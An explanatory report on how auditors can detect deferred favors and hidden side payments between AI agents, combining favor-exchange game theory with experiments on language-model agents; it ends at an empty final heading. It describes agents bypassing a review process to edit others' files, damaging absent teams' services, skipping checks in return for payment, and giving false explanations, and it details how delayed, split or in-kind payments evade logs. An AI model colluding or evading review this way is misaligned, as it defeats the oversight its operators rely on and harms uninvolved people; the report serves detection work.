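# Detecting deferred favors and delayed payments between AI agents that interact repeatedly

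## What a deferred payment between AI agents is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, spending a budget, running programs or approving requests, and it can deal with other agents. Two agents that interact repeatedly can trade favors over time. One helps the other today and gets something back next month, perhaps in several small pieces or as a different kind of help. People have long traded favors this way, including inspectors with the firms they inspect and legislators with one another. Between AI agents, these trades can be hard to detect because each step on its own can look like ordinary work.

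A deferred payment requires the agents to deal with each other repeatedly, so that one can repay the other later. It also requires memory, which for an AI agent usually means notes or saved conversations that it reads before acting. At least one of the agents must also have discretion, since there is no reason to offer anything in return for a decision that a written rule already settles.

Software development already brings agents together on roughly these terms. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that were both written and reviewed by AI agents. In 45,269 of them, the author and a reviewer were different products, and that group grew from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. Fewer than one in ten of the agent-written pull requests in the study had any AI review,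 and people may have reviewed the same changes too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at popular projects, where agents were the only recorded reviewers of 7,625 of the 12,975 agent-written pull requests that were reviewed. Agents also trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 agents bargained over their owners' belongings for a week and made 186 real deals without human sign-off, though Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents like this. Those deals were made openly, and unannounced ones would be harder to detect.

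### What an auditor can see

The auditor is whoever examines the agents' records, or runs tests on the agents, to find hidden arrangements. It could be a compliance team, an outside firm or another AI system. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that platforms log the agents' messages to each other with timestamps, their actions (bids, allocations, calls to other software) and everything they read from or write to lasting memory. An auditor with these logs can reconstruct who passed what to whom, who decided what, and in which order. The logs show an agent's reasons only where the agent wrote them down, and the written reasons may not be the ones that drove the decision.

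Real records are often less complete. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup whose coding agents worked through employees' accounts on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. For each approval, GitHub recorded the account, the code version, the outcome and the time. From 3 October 2026 the company merged 263 changes under its review rule, and 71 of them rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub showed all 71 as ordinary approvals by the lead. Manji, who was the lead, had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, and kept no record of which. Transcripts of the agents' sessions filled some of the gaps, but the coding tool deletes them after about thirty days. Although nobody in this case was trading favors, an auditor looking into a favor returned after six weeks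 would have a transcript of only the return favor.

### One bargain in four forms

Suppose a company runs two agents. Agent A processes data and often has spare compute credits (prepaid computer time). Agent B reviews A's requests for access to a dataset, a bigger budget, or an exception to a schedule. Written rules settle most requests. B has discretion over the rest, which the company has told it to judge on their merits. The company also lets its agents lend each other spare credits, so it is normal for A to send credits to B.

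A transfer is anything of value that one agent passes to another: money, compute, data or work. A favorable decision is a discretionary act by one agent that benefits another, such as an approval, a vote or an allocation. The base rate is how often favorable decisions occur when no arrangement exists. B's base rate for decisions in A's favor is about 0.2 a day, or one every five days.

Now let A and B agree on a price of 100 credits for one approval that B would otherwise have refused. They could carry out the bargain in any of these ways:

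| Form | What A transfers | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at once | 100 credits on day 1 | Approves on day 1 |
| Payment with a long delay | 100 credits on day 1 | Approves on day 24 |
| Payment in small pieces | 10 credits on each of ten days, spread over a month | Approves somewhere in the middle of the month |
| Payment in another kind | A night's work on day 1, cleaning a dataset that B had to clean | Approves on day 24 |

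If B repays A's favor immediately, the log shows two entries minutes apart. A simple search for such pairs will find the repayment, along with some innocent pairs, because B decides something in A's favor on roughly one day in five anyway. If the approval that repays the favor comes on day 24, B can be expected to have made four or five other favorable decisions in the meantime (23 days × 0.2 = 4.6), and nothing in the log distinguishes the approval from them.

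If A pays B through several small loans, there is no single large transfer that the auditor might notice. Each ten-credit loan is worth less than an approval, though together they are worth enough to pay for one. If A instead pays in work, such as cleaning a dataset for B, a search of the credit ledger won't find the payment. The auditor would have to know that cleaning the dataset was B's job, and then estimate the value of having someone else do it.

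The favor B sells can be just as hard to spot. *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two arrangements between a supervisor and the person supervised. In the standard one, the pair agree to misreport the supervisor's findings after the supervisor has investigated. In the other, the supervised person pays beforehand and the supervisor does not investigate. In the example, the second arrangement would mean that B skips checks in return for payment, and the log would have no entry for those checks.

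A favor is a transfer or favorable decision that involves some loss to the giver and that the giver's task does not require. A side payment is a transfer outside the sanctioned exchange that the giver makes to influence the recipient's decisions. In the table, A's credits are side payments in the first three rows, and A's night of work is one in the last. Game theorists often use the term for something more binding. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), players make binding offers before a game begins to pay one another depending on how the other plays. A and B have no contract and no court, so if B repays A, it does so because of what it stands to lose in later dealings.

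A quid pro quo is an exchange in which each side acts on condition that the other does. Deferred reciprocity means returning a favor after a delay, possibly in pieces or in another form, whether or not anyone set a condition. Every row of the table describes a quid pro quo, and all but the first involve some delay.

When agents interact over many rounds, it is useful to track a favor balance, which is the favors one agent has done for another minus those it has received from that agent. If A has done B five favors and had three back, A's balance with B is +2 and B's balance with A is −2. A simple count treats a night of data cleaning and a ten-credit loan as equal, so an auditor may prefer to weight favors by the resources each required. Tracking the balance also depends on each agent keeping the same identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out, in an analysis of reputation, that an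 agent with no tie to a verified owner may be able to replace its identity easily, which would also let it escape its debts. Worse for the auditor, two agents that changed names but kept their memories could continue an old balance while the records showed only a series of short relationships.

### Bargain, goodwill and shared preference

An auditor finds that agent A lent agent B 100 credits and that B approved a borderline request of A's 23 days later. A conditional bargain would explain this, with A lending the credits to get the approval and B giving it because of the loan. In such a bargain, neither agent would have acted if it had expected the other to default.

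Ordinary goodwill would also explain a favor between agents. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, ran online field experiments in real social networks to measure how much different motives contribute to giving. People gave 52 percent more to friends than to random strangers because of the friendship itself. The prospect of meeting again added 24 percent when the gift created more value than it cost. These proportions may not hold for AI agents, but the larger effect came from the motive that expected nothing in return, which is a reason not to assume that every favor is part of a bargain. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, also observed AI agents helping one another with no shared reward and no instruction to help.

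A favor can also create goodwill without a deal. B might read in its notes that A lent it credits in a week when B was short of them, and out of gratitude judge A's next request more kindly, even though neither agent set any terms.

Or the two agents may want the same outcome. For example, both may be working toward a release at the end of the month. A lends credits because B's tests are holding up the release, and B approves the exception because it saves a day. Each would have acted the same way if the other had done nothing. Agents may also agree because they have a common origin. Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data, similar designs or a common environment can look like coordination where there is none. Common origins are not rare. In 208,145 of the pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected, the same product wrote and reviewed the change.

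The quality of A's requests also matters because it sets the base rate. CodeRabbit, an AI reviewing tool in the same data, suggested restructuring the code much more often when the author was Claude Code than when it was Copilot (35.0 versus 10.5 percent). Selvanayagam and Ghaleb caution that the difference may come from the code rather than the reviewer. Similarly, B may approve many of A's requests because they are good. The 0.2 in the example is assumed. A real auditor has to estimate it from a period that may already contain the arrangement, and Idowu and colleagues note that there may be no agreement on what uncoordinated behavior looks like in new applications.

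### Who loses, and why reciprocity is often welcome

The company uses B to learn about A's requests, and it is the first to lose when A can buy B's approval. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes this loss in human organizations with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the parts arrived. If the owner can observe every payment, a flat salary keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the engineer and the worker can pay each other in secret, they do best when the engineer reports few faults and they split the proceeds. Tirole calls the engineer "completely useless" in this case, and the owner would do better not to hire one.

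This is an extreme case, as Tirole says. If the owner can later observe something that reflects the true quality of the parts, they can tie the engineer's pay to it and regain some control. But his other observations fit AI agents uncomfortably well. He expected hidden transfers to be mostly non-monetary, and he argued that long relationships help such coalitions hold. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* takes a non-monetary example among humans from the sociologist Michel Crozier. Middle managers with no power to hire, fire or promote gain from cordial relations with their subordinates and shade their reports to top management.

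The exchange harms others besides the company. If B hands out a limited budget, any credits it gives to A's weak request are unavailable for someone else's strong one. If B controls access to a dataset, a careless approval harms the people whose data is in it, who have no part in the exchange and may never hear of it.

Reciprocity is not suspect in itself. If A lends B credits in weeks when A is idle, and B does the same in return, the company gets more work out of the same budget without a contract for each loan. In experiments by Leider and colleagues, repeated contact likewise let people reward one another for favors that left the group better off. Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the task of distinguishing such cooperation from harmful collusion, and they warn that penalizing all coordination alike would stop agents from cooperating where it does good. In the running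 example, the boundary depends on what B gives back. The company's rules let B lend spare credits, but B owes the company an impartial judgment, so B cannot properly trade it away.

### The auditor's three questions

To test for a link, the auditor checks whether B's favorable decisions follow A's transfers more often than expected from the base rate of 0.2 a day. The auditor can determine this much from the logs if they go back far enough and the base rate is reliable.

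To tell whether the link is causal, the auditor needs to know whether B would have approved this request if A had kept its credits. Loans and borderline requests could both increase in a busy week before a release without either causing the other.

A bargain differs from gratitude because it is conditional, meaning that one side acted on the understanding that the other would give something in return. In both cases, the transfer changed B's decision and the company lost the impartial review it wanted. An auditor who alleges a quid pro quo therefore has to show that understanding as well as the effect on B's decision.

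## How favors are owed and repaid without a contract

Economists use a repeated favor game to study how players can trade favors without a contract. Two players meet repeatedly, and in each period each has probability p of being able to do the other a favor. A favor lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, with b larger than c. The giver gets nothing in return at the time, so a player who cared only about the present would never do a favor.

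The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a benefit one period later is worth relative to the same benefit today. For an AI agent, δ can also include the chance that the relationship lasts another period, because an agent can't repay a favor after its company has replaced it or deleted its notes.

### When each player can see the other's opportunities

Suppose each player can see when the other could have helped. Both follow a simple rule: do every favor you can, and stop for good once the other refuses one. A player who refuses saves c today. From the next period on, that player loses an exchange that would have brought in favors worth pb per period on average, at an average cost of pc. The discounted periods add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Refusing therefore doesn't pay as long as

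c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · p(b − c)

Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, give an equivalent condition, δ ≥ c/[c + p(b − c)].

If b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.1, each player gains 0.2 per period on average from the exchange, so δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 5, which means δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If opportunities came only once in a hundred periods, δ would have to be at least 0.98, so the agents would need to be very patient or very sure of meeting again.

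The same condition shows why agents might pay in small pieces. If they split each favor into ten parts, each with a tenth of the cost and value, and opportunities come ten times as often (here, every period), the average gain per period is still 0.2. But a player can save only 0.1 by refusing, so the required δ falls from 5/6 to 1/3.

### How long a giver can wait

Now consider one favor that the other player repays after L periods. The giver pays c today and receives b later, which is worth δ^L · b today. Giving first pays as long as δ^L · b ≥ c, or

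L ≤ ln(b/c) / ln(1/δ)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the longest acceptable delay is 21 periods at δ = 0.95 and 109 periods at δ = 0.99. In the running example, B's approval comes 23 days after A's loan. If a period is a day and the approval is worth three times what the loan cost A, A would accept this bargain at δ = 0.99 but not at δ = 0.95.

This formula assumes repayment is certain. If A expects B to repay only with probability q, then qb replaces b. At q = 0.5, the longest delay falls to 7 periods at δ = 0.95 and 40 at δ = 0.99, and if q is below one third, A shouldn't give at all. The formula also covers only the giver's side. When repayment is due, B already has the credits and will approve only if the future relationship is worth more to it than what it gives up by approving. A long delay therefore requires both a patient giver and a debtor that still expects to gain enough from the relationship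 to repay.

### When a player can pretend to have nothing to give

Agents often can't see when others are able to do a favor. B may not know whether A has spare credits this week, and A may not know whether B had any discretion over a request. An agent can therefore accept favors and avoid returning them by claiming it had no chance to help. If agents never punished a period without a favor, they would have no reason to give, but punishing every such period would end most honest relationships, since with p = 0.1 most periods pass without a favor anyway.

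One solution is to keep count. In a chip strategy, each favor earns the giver a notional token, or chip, that entitles the giver to a later favor. The chips exist only in the players' memories. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, analyze the following version, in which at most one player has an opportunity in any period:

1. Each player starts with n chips, so there are 2n in all.
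2. A player who can do a favor does it, and the other player hands over a chip.
3. A player who already holds all 2n chips does no more favors, because the other has no chip to give in return.
4. A player who has run out of chips gets one back by doing a favor, and the normal exchange resumes.

With n = 2, a stretch of dealings between A and B might go like this:

| Event | A's chips | B's chips | A's favor balance |
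|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A lends B credits | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| A lends B credits again | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| A has spare credits but keeps them | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| B approves a borderline request of A's | 3 | 1 | +1 |

A's favor balance is always its number of chips minus n. It can't go above +2 or below −2.

This works even if neither player can see the other's opportunities to help. If A hides one, A saves the cost of the favor but doesn't earn a chip, so A will be honest if a chip is worth more than the favor costs. Olszewski and Safronov show that it is, for any n, once the players are patient enough. For extremely patient players with b = 3, c = 1 and n = 2, a player's first chip is worth 2.6 by their formula and the fourth is worth 1.4, both more than the cost of 1. The first is worth most because a player with no chips can't receive favors, while the fourth mainly lets its owner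 stop giving for a while.

Chips waste some favors because a player who holds all of them passes up any opportunity to do another favor. In the long run, the players spend equal time at each of the 2n + 1 possible chip counts, so each player holds all the chips for 1/(2n + 1) of the time. With n = 2, each player passes up one opportunity in five. More chips would waste fewer favors but also weaken the reason to give. Kawahara (2019) explains in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate* that a player with many chips is far from running out, so the penalty for hiding an opportunity is distant and does little to deter it.

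Patience therefore limits the number of chips. Solving the equations for b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.1 gives these limits:

| δ | Longest wait for a certain repayment | Most chips each player can start with | Opportunities passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 periods | 1 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 109 periods | 2 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 1,098 periods | 8 | 6% |
| 0.9999 | 10,985 periods | 27 | 2% |

Kawahara proves that the largest workable number of chips grows at the rate (1 − δ)^(−1/2) as δ approaches 1. Making 1 − δ a hundred times smaller allows about ten times as many chips. The jump from 2 to 27 in the table is a little larger because chips come in whole numbers. The loss from unused favors shrinks at the rate (1 − δ)^(1/2), and Kawahara shows that no equilibrium based on the public history of favors can shrink it faster.

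The longest wait for a repayment grows much faster than the number of chips. Agents that would each wait 109 periods can still sustain a gap of only two favors. An auditor might therefore find long lags between favors in a record where the favor balance stays close to zero.

### What happens when a player runs out

In the version above, a player without chips receives nothing until it does a favor, however long that takes. Olszewski and Safronov describe variants in which the indebted player has to do several favors, or a random number of them, before the exchange resumes. In the economist Markus Möbius's original 2001 model, cooperation instead breaks down when a player has issued a certain number of chips.

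Whatever the rule, running out of chips has to leave a player worse off, or chips would have no value. The size of the loss matters too, because players will claim favors they hardly need if chips are worth too little, and will hoard chips and turn down very helpful favors if chips are worth too much. The period without favors also has to be short on average, since both players lose by it.

### Why unequal partners need a different exchange rate

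One chip per favor works when the two players need favors equally often. Olszewski and Safronov illustrate the problem with unequal needs through an example in which two players share an apple each period. With probability θ, player 1 values the apple more; otherwise player 2 does. Only player 1 knows who values it more, and announces "mine" or "yours." Player 1 loses a chip by taking the apple and gains one by giving it up.

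If θ is one half, this works well for patient players with enough chips. If θ is 0.6, player 1 spends chips faster than it earns them and keeps running out. Starting with more chips doesn't solve the problem, because as the number of chips grows, the share of periods in which player 1 has none approaches (2θ − 1)/(2θ), or one sixth in this case. In those periods, the apple goes to player 2 regardless of who values it more.

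The remedy is for player 1 to hand over a chip only with probability (1 − θ)/θ, which is two thirds here, when it takes the apple. On average, chips then flow equally in both directions. Both players have to see the same random draw so that they agree on whether a chip changed hands. Two AI agents could use the last digit of a shared timestamp as the draw.

A and B will probably need something like this, because A may have spare credits to lend every few days, while a borderline request for B to approve may come up once a month. They could agree to count several loans as equal to one approval.

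If favors can be small, medium or large, even these random chips may fall short of full efficiency. In a companion paper, *Efficient chip strategies in repeated games* (2018), Olszewski and Safronov therefore let the chance of earning a chip rise with the amount of help given. A player who runs out of chips is suspended for a fixed number of periods and then gets one back. Under stronger assumptions, they also extend the method to more than two players. Several players may then contribute to one favor and several may benefit from it, so the group has to decide who owes a chip to whom.

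### Debts that shrink, and prices that move

Chip strategies give a favor from last year the same weight as one from last week. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, find an arrangement in which old debts count for less. They allow favors of any size up to a maximum. Their benchmark is a simpler exchange in which the player who owes a favor does one when it can, and the other does nothing until then. With b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.1, this one-favor-at-a-time exchange works when δ is at least 5/6, the same threshold as when opportunities are visible. But because opportunities are hidden, half of them go unused.

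In the improved version, the player who is owed a favor still gives a little when it can, because its claim shrinks whenever a period passes without a favor from either side. At δ = 0.95, the debtor initially owes a full favor, while the creditor should give only 0.07 of one if it gets the chance. If neither does a favor, these amounts move toward each other, reaching 0.78 and 0.29 after five periods and 0.66 and 0.41 after ten.

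This beats the one-favor-at-a-time exchange whenever δ is above the threshold, but the improvement can be small. At δ = 0.95, the two players are willing to give a combined 1.07 favors per period instead of 1. A chip strategy in which each player starts with one chip averages 1.33 in the long run.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also examine a harsher rule, under which both players suffer if neither does a favor in a given period. This can work when such periods are rare, because the players then seldom trigger the punishment by accident. If b is three times c, each player must have an opportunity to do a favor in more than a quarter of all periods. Players who meet this condition may do best to start by doing every favor they can for one period. If either does a favor in that period, they settle into trading favors. If neither does, they risk a breakdown.

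In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn let the exchange rate vary, so how much future help a favor earns depends on what the giver is already owed, and claims can gain or lose value over time. The conference version, Hopenhayn and Hauser's *Trading favors* (2004), includes what they call forgiveness, where the two players' prospects tend to become more equal after a period in which neither does a favor. According to Olszewski and Safronov, Hauser and Hopenhayn's numerical examples show quite large gains over ordinary chips for some parameter values. Kawahara's result is that such refinements can't make the remaining loss shrink at a faster rate, which limits how much they can matter for very patient players.

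### How people trade favors in the laboratory

Self-interested players could follow these strategies. Degan and colleagues tested how far people do, using 194 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a Canadian laboratory between 2019 and 2022. The computer paired participants randomly and anonymously. In each round, both members of a pair decided whether to do the other a favor worth 10 points. The favor cost the giver either 1 point or a much larger amount, and only the giver knew which. Each player had a 45 percent chance of the low cost, and the two never had it in the same round.

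After each round, the pair continued with probability 0.85, which corresponds to δ. A match lasted between six and seven rounds on average, and then participants got new partners. If the costs had been visible, a δ of about 0.2 would have been enough to support favors at the low cost, so these conditions were far easier than those in the example with b = 3 and p = 0.1.

The researchers set the high cost at 11 points in some sessions and 15 in others. At either cost, the giver lost more than the recipient gained. They also displayed the favor balance in large type in half of the sessions. In the other sessions, participants could work it out from the history on their screens.

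On average across sessions, people did favors 54 percent of the time when the cost was low and 11 percent of the time when it was high. On a scale where 0 means doing favors only at the high cost and 1 means only at the low cost, the pairs averaged 0.63. People gained much of the available benefit, but less than they would have with the better equilibrium strategies.

Degan and colleagues then estimated how many people followed each of 19 strategies, using the last five matches of each session. Three of them had clear support in the final estimates: never doing favors, doing a favor whenever it was cheap regardless of history, and a strategy with a limited favor balance that is mathematically equivalent to a chip strategy. (The last column combines limits of one and two favors.)

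| High cost | Balance on screen | Never | Whenever cheap | Chip strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 46.3% | 26.5% | 12.4% |
| 11 | No | 51.9% | 14.8% | 28.5% |
| 15 | Yes | 43.8% | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| 11 | Yes | 18.9% | 41.9% | 39.1% |

Chip strategies were more common when the screen showed the balance of favors, by 12 percentage points at the higher cost and 11 at the lower. The individual estimates have standard errors of roughly six to ten points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. How often people did favors also didn't change significantly. Still, an agent that keeps a tally of favors in its notes gives itself much the same reminder.

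The chip estimates are probably too low, because someone with a generous limit may never reach it in a short match, and the method then counts them as someone who does every cheap favor. A separate analysis supports the idea that people keep track of favors. Participants who had given more than they had received were about 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to do another cheap favor, though this effect was statistically weak in one of the four conditions.

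Self-interest explains only part of the behavior. Many people did every low-cost favor, even though this isn't an equilibrium when costs are private, since a player gains by pretending that the cost is high. People also avoided a strategy in which whoever has fallen too far behind must do a favor even at the high cost. When the high cost was 11, that strategy was an equilibrium and would have earned them more than the chip strategies they used. They seemed willing to let a generous partner skip some favors, but not to make a very costly repayment themselves.

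### What each strategy would leave in the records

An auditor who suspects an arrangement between A and B can ask what the records would look like under each rule:

| Rule the agents follow | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Do every favor while opportunities are visible | Nearly every opportunity used, and a favor balance that can drift without limit. After one refusal, favors stop in both directions. |
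| One favor at a time | Strict alternation between A and B, with irregular gaps. |
| Chips, one per favor | Runs of favors in one direction, but a balance that stays within fixed limits. At a limit, the agent that is ahead stops giving until the other has given. |
| Chips at an unequal rate | A raw count of favors that drifts in one direction, and a balance that stays limited only at the agents' own exchange rate. |
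| Debts that shrink | Smaller repayments after longer quiet periods, while the agent that is owed gives more. |
| Punishment for quiet periods | Frequent favors from both agents, then a quiet period and a sharp drop on both sides. |

Under a chip strategy, a loan may have no specific approval that repays it. A's third loan might follow two of B's approvals and precede another, and only the running total matters to the agents. After a favor tips an even balance, the balance takes n/p periods on average to become even again, where n is the number of chips each agent starts with. With p = 0.1, that is 10 periods if each agent starts with one chip and 80 if each starts with eight. Patient agents can use more chips, so their debts tend to stay open longer, which makes it harder to link a given transfer to a given decision.

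Limits on the balance, which a statistical test can look for, are a better clue, and so is how an agent behaves at a limit. Suppose A has given two more favors than it has received, has idle credits, and turns down a request from B that it would normally grant. If A repeatedly does this and then starts lending again right after B's next approval, simple generosity is a poor explanation. The auditor may notice this more easily than B, because the company's logs can show that A had credits to spare when it told B it had none.

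Short records will often fit several strategies at once. Degan and colleagues sorted individual matches by the strategies they fitted, allowing for a 10 percent error rate. In the sessions with a high cost of 15 and no balance on the screen, 144 of the 260 observations fitted a chip strategy, 126 fitted never doing favors, and 124 fitted doing them whenever they were cheap, with many observations counted more than once. Until one of the players reaches a limit, someone following a chip strategy behaves the same as someone who does every cheap favor out of goodwill.

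## What experiments show about favors between AI agents

An auditor needs to know how often AI agents help each other while getting nothing in return before treating a series of favors as an exchange. Researchers have measured this for agents built on large language models. They have also observed such agents offering favors, promising not to check each other, and reacting to a partner's earlier actions.

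### Help without any chance of repayment

Choudhury and colleagues built a benchmark called FavorBench to measure how often agents help each other outside the approved process. Two agents running on the same model share a code repository in which each file has an owner. One agent, the requester, has tasks that require changing a file that belongs to the other agent, the owner. The owner's tasks need only its own files. The requester can't edit the owner's files, and both agents have instructions to send such changes to a reviewer, a simple program that approves only harmless ones.

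Each run has twelve tasks, and the agents remember the earlier ones. The reviewer responds during the first two tasks and is unavailable for the other ten. The requester is then stuck unless the owner edits the file itself, which the owner's permissions allow but the review process does not. Choudhury and colleagues count that edit as a favor. Nobody tells the owner to help, and editing the file uses some of its limited turns without earning it points, since each agent scores only for its own tests.

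The requester can never return the favor, because the roles stay the same for the whole run and the owner never needs anything from the requester. FavorBench therefore measures a base rate of help between agents that have no arrangement. These are the results for 50 runs per model, with 500 tasks in which the reviewer was unavailable:

| Model | Tasks with a favor | Runs with at least one favor | Share of favors the owner volunteered |
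|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 84% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 64% | 89.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 50% | 28.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0% | 50% | 22.1% |

A favor was volunteered if the requester asked only the reviewer, but the owner saw the message and made the change anyway. The other favors followed a direct request. Owners explicitly refused in only 1.4 percent of tasks across the main runs. When they didn't help, they usually did nothing or said they approved of the change without making it.

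Favors were spread very unevenly across runs. With Gemini, half of the runs had no favors, while the other half averaged 8.6 favors in ten tasks. If every task had independently had a 43.2 percent chance of a favor, fewer than one run in 200 would have had none. Differences between the repositories may explain part of this, but some pairs also seem to have settled into a habit of helping. This contrast appeared in FavorBench even though the agents could not gain from a bargain, so finding dozens of favors between one pair of agents and none between another does not by itself show an auditor that the first pair has a private bargain.

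Favors also became more common as a run went on. In a set of 20 GPT runs, the owner helped in 65 percent of runs on the first task without a reviewer, and in 85 to 95 percent from the sixth task onward. Hope of a return favor would not easily explain this increase, because it came after several tasks in which the owners had received nothing back. Some owners may have hoped for a return favor at first.

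Choudhury and colleagues repeated the test on real open-source code, with tasks adapted from a benchmark called CooperBench. The owner could do the favor by approving the requester's pending change, much as B does for A in the running example. All four models did at least one favor in 95 percent of their runs. Claude, which had helped least in FavorBench, helped most here, on 89 percent of tasks. A base rate from one workplace may therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the agents run on the same model.

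The CooperBench runs also give some evidence on whether the agents were exchanging favors. If they were, removing their memory of earlier tasks should have made favors less common. GPT did favors on 56 percent of tasks with memory and 61 percent without it. DeepSeek hardly changed, at 46.5 percent with memory and 45 percent without. Only Gemini helped noticeably more with memory, at 87.5 percent compared with 71 percent. Most of the help therefore did not depend on memory of earlier tasks.

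### What raises and lowers the base rate

The agents used favors to work around a blockage, so the biggest influence on the favor rate was whether the normal process worked. When the reviewer stayed available throughout, the favor rate fell from 54 percent to zero, and the share of tasks that requesters completed rose from 54 percent to 93 percent.

An auditor may see a sudden series of favors caused by an outage. Suppose A lends B credits on Monday and the company's approval system fails on Wednesday. If B then starts approving A's requests without checking them, the approvals will look like repayment, although B might have done the same without the loan.

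Choudhury and colleagues then varied the conditions, using GPT and 20 runs for each version:

| Condition | Tasks with a favor |
|---|---|
| Standard setup, 15 turns per task for the owner | 86% |
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
| Agents may edit only what their own task requires | 0% |
| 8 turns for the owner | 43% |
| 4 turns for the owner | 0% |
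| 4 turns for the owner, with an instruction to help if possible | 87% |

Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped the direct requests, but owners still read the messages to the reviewer and volunteered to help. Removing the shared channel ended the volunteering, and every remaining favor followed a direct request. To estimate how much two agents will help each other, an auditor should therefore find out what each could see of the other's problems.

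The rule limiting agents to their own task worked completely. Owners still finished all their own tasks, but requesters could not finish theirs. In the running example, such a rule would stop A from cleaning B's dataset overnight. If A cleaned it anyway, a helpful disposition would be a less plausible explanation. The rule would affect B's approvals much less, because deciding on A's requests is B's own task.

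The last three rows of the table suggest that owners' willingness to help depended on how much it interfered with their own work. With four turns, owners put their own work first and did no favors. They could still help, because an explicit instruction brought the rate back up to 87 percent. By this standard, an agent that keeps doing favors when it is short of time or compute is behaving unusually, although the evidence comes from one model.

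### Harm to teams that took no part

Half of the FavorBench tasks without a reviewer were traps, in which the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. In one, the requester needed larger pages of data, and the owner raised a limit shared by all services from 100 to 1,000. A separate limit for the requester's service would have solved the problem safely. Every trap had a safe solution of this kind, and the visible tests did not detect the damage.

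Across all the main runs, 43.7 percent of the favors on trap tasks harmed an absent team. Claude caused almost no harm. For the other three models, the rate depended partly on what the agents had seen during the first two tasks. When those tasks were harmless, the rates were 49.7 percent for GPT, 70.3 percent for DeepSeek and 75.2 percent for Gemini. When the agents had seen the reviewer reject harmful changes, the rates were 25.0 percent for GPT, 52.3 percent for DeepSeek and 42.5 percent for Gemini.

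Agents could also learn to help more carefully. In a GPT test made up only of trap tasks, a penalty for harmful favors reduced the share of favors that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. Agents also did favors less often, on 70.5 percent of tasks, down from 77.5. Showing agents exactly which earlier edit had broken something lowered the harmful share to 20.7 percent, and they did favors on 87 percent of tasks.

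The owners damaged other teams' services without getting anything in return, apparently because they were thinking about the requester's problem and had not looked for other users of the file. This weakens an auditor's argument that B would have approved something so damaging only in return for a favor from A.

### Offers of a favor in return

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) put agents in a conflict where a trade could have helped, whereas FavorBench gave its agents nothing to bargain over. In a simulated company, employees' personal AI agents divide up work over a chat system. Two data scientists must take different tasks, and one task means working with a colleague whom both want to avoid because he has harassed them. Their agents know this from private messages and have instructions not to reveal it. Both data scientists are better prepared for the task that neither wants.

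Across nine models, 31 of the 180 agents representing the two data scientists offered the other agent a favor in exchange for taking the unwanted task. The favors included reviewing the other's work and handing over a project. Some agents just wrote "I owe you one," which is a promise to repay later without specifying how. Of the 20 agents run on each model, 11 offered a favor with Claude Opus 5, 9 with Qwen3.8-Flash, and none with GPT-5.6 Sol.

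Few of these offers depended on the other side taking the unwanted task. Claude Opus 5 mostly promised its support regardless of who ended up with the task. Qwen's written reasoning suggests that its offers served several purposes, which Taraz and colleagues classify as strategic, consoling, rhetorical or grateful. An auditor who searched the messages for promises of help would find all four kinds, but only an offer made to win the other agent's agreement would be a proposed quid pro quo.

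The offers rarely worked. The other agent mentioned an offer among its reasons for taking the unwanted task in only one run, with the model Kimi K3. Most negotiations ended in deadlock. In runs with the seven open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained model), the two agents agreed on a valid division of work in 16 of 70 runs.

The setup made a trade unattractive, so this failure is weak evidence about smaller favors. To get a favor such as a code review, an agent would have had to assign an employee to work with someone who had harassed her. The promises were also unreliable. The employees would have had to keep them but hadn't authorized them, and in one run an agent promised access to meetings that its own employee didn't attend. An agent that thought repayment unlikely had good reason to refuse. Each run ended with the staffing decision, so nobody could observe whether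 the agents honored their promises.

Unconditional gestures were more common in a related set of runs, in which the two data scientists had already told each other that they wanted to avoid the same colleague. In 105 of these runs, one data scientist's agent read that conversation and then wrote to the other agent. In 74 of the 105, it offered support or declined to push the other toward the unwanted task. In 26, it pressed the other to take the task and made no such gesture. Taraz and colleagues point out that the gestures may have been tactical too.

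The same experiment shows that auditors can't rely much on the reasons agents give. Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading explanations, usually about skills or schedules. These agents invented professional reasons to protect a confidence, and agents could do the same to protect a bargain.

### Promises not to check each other

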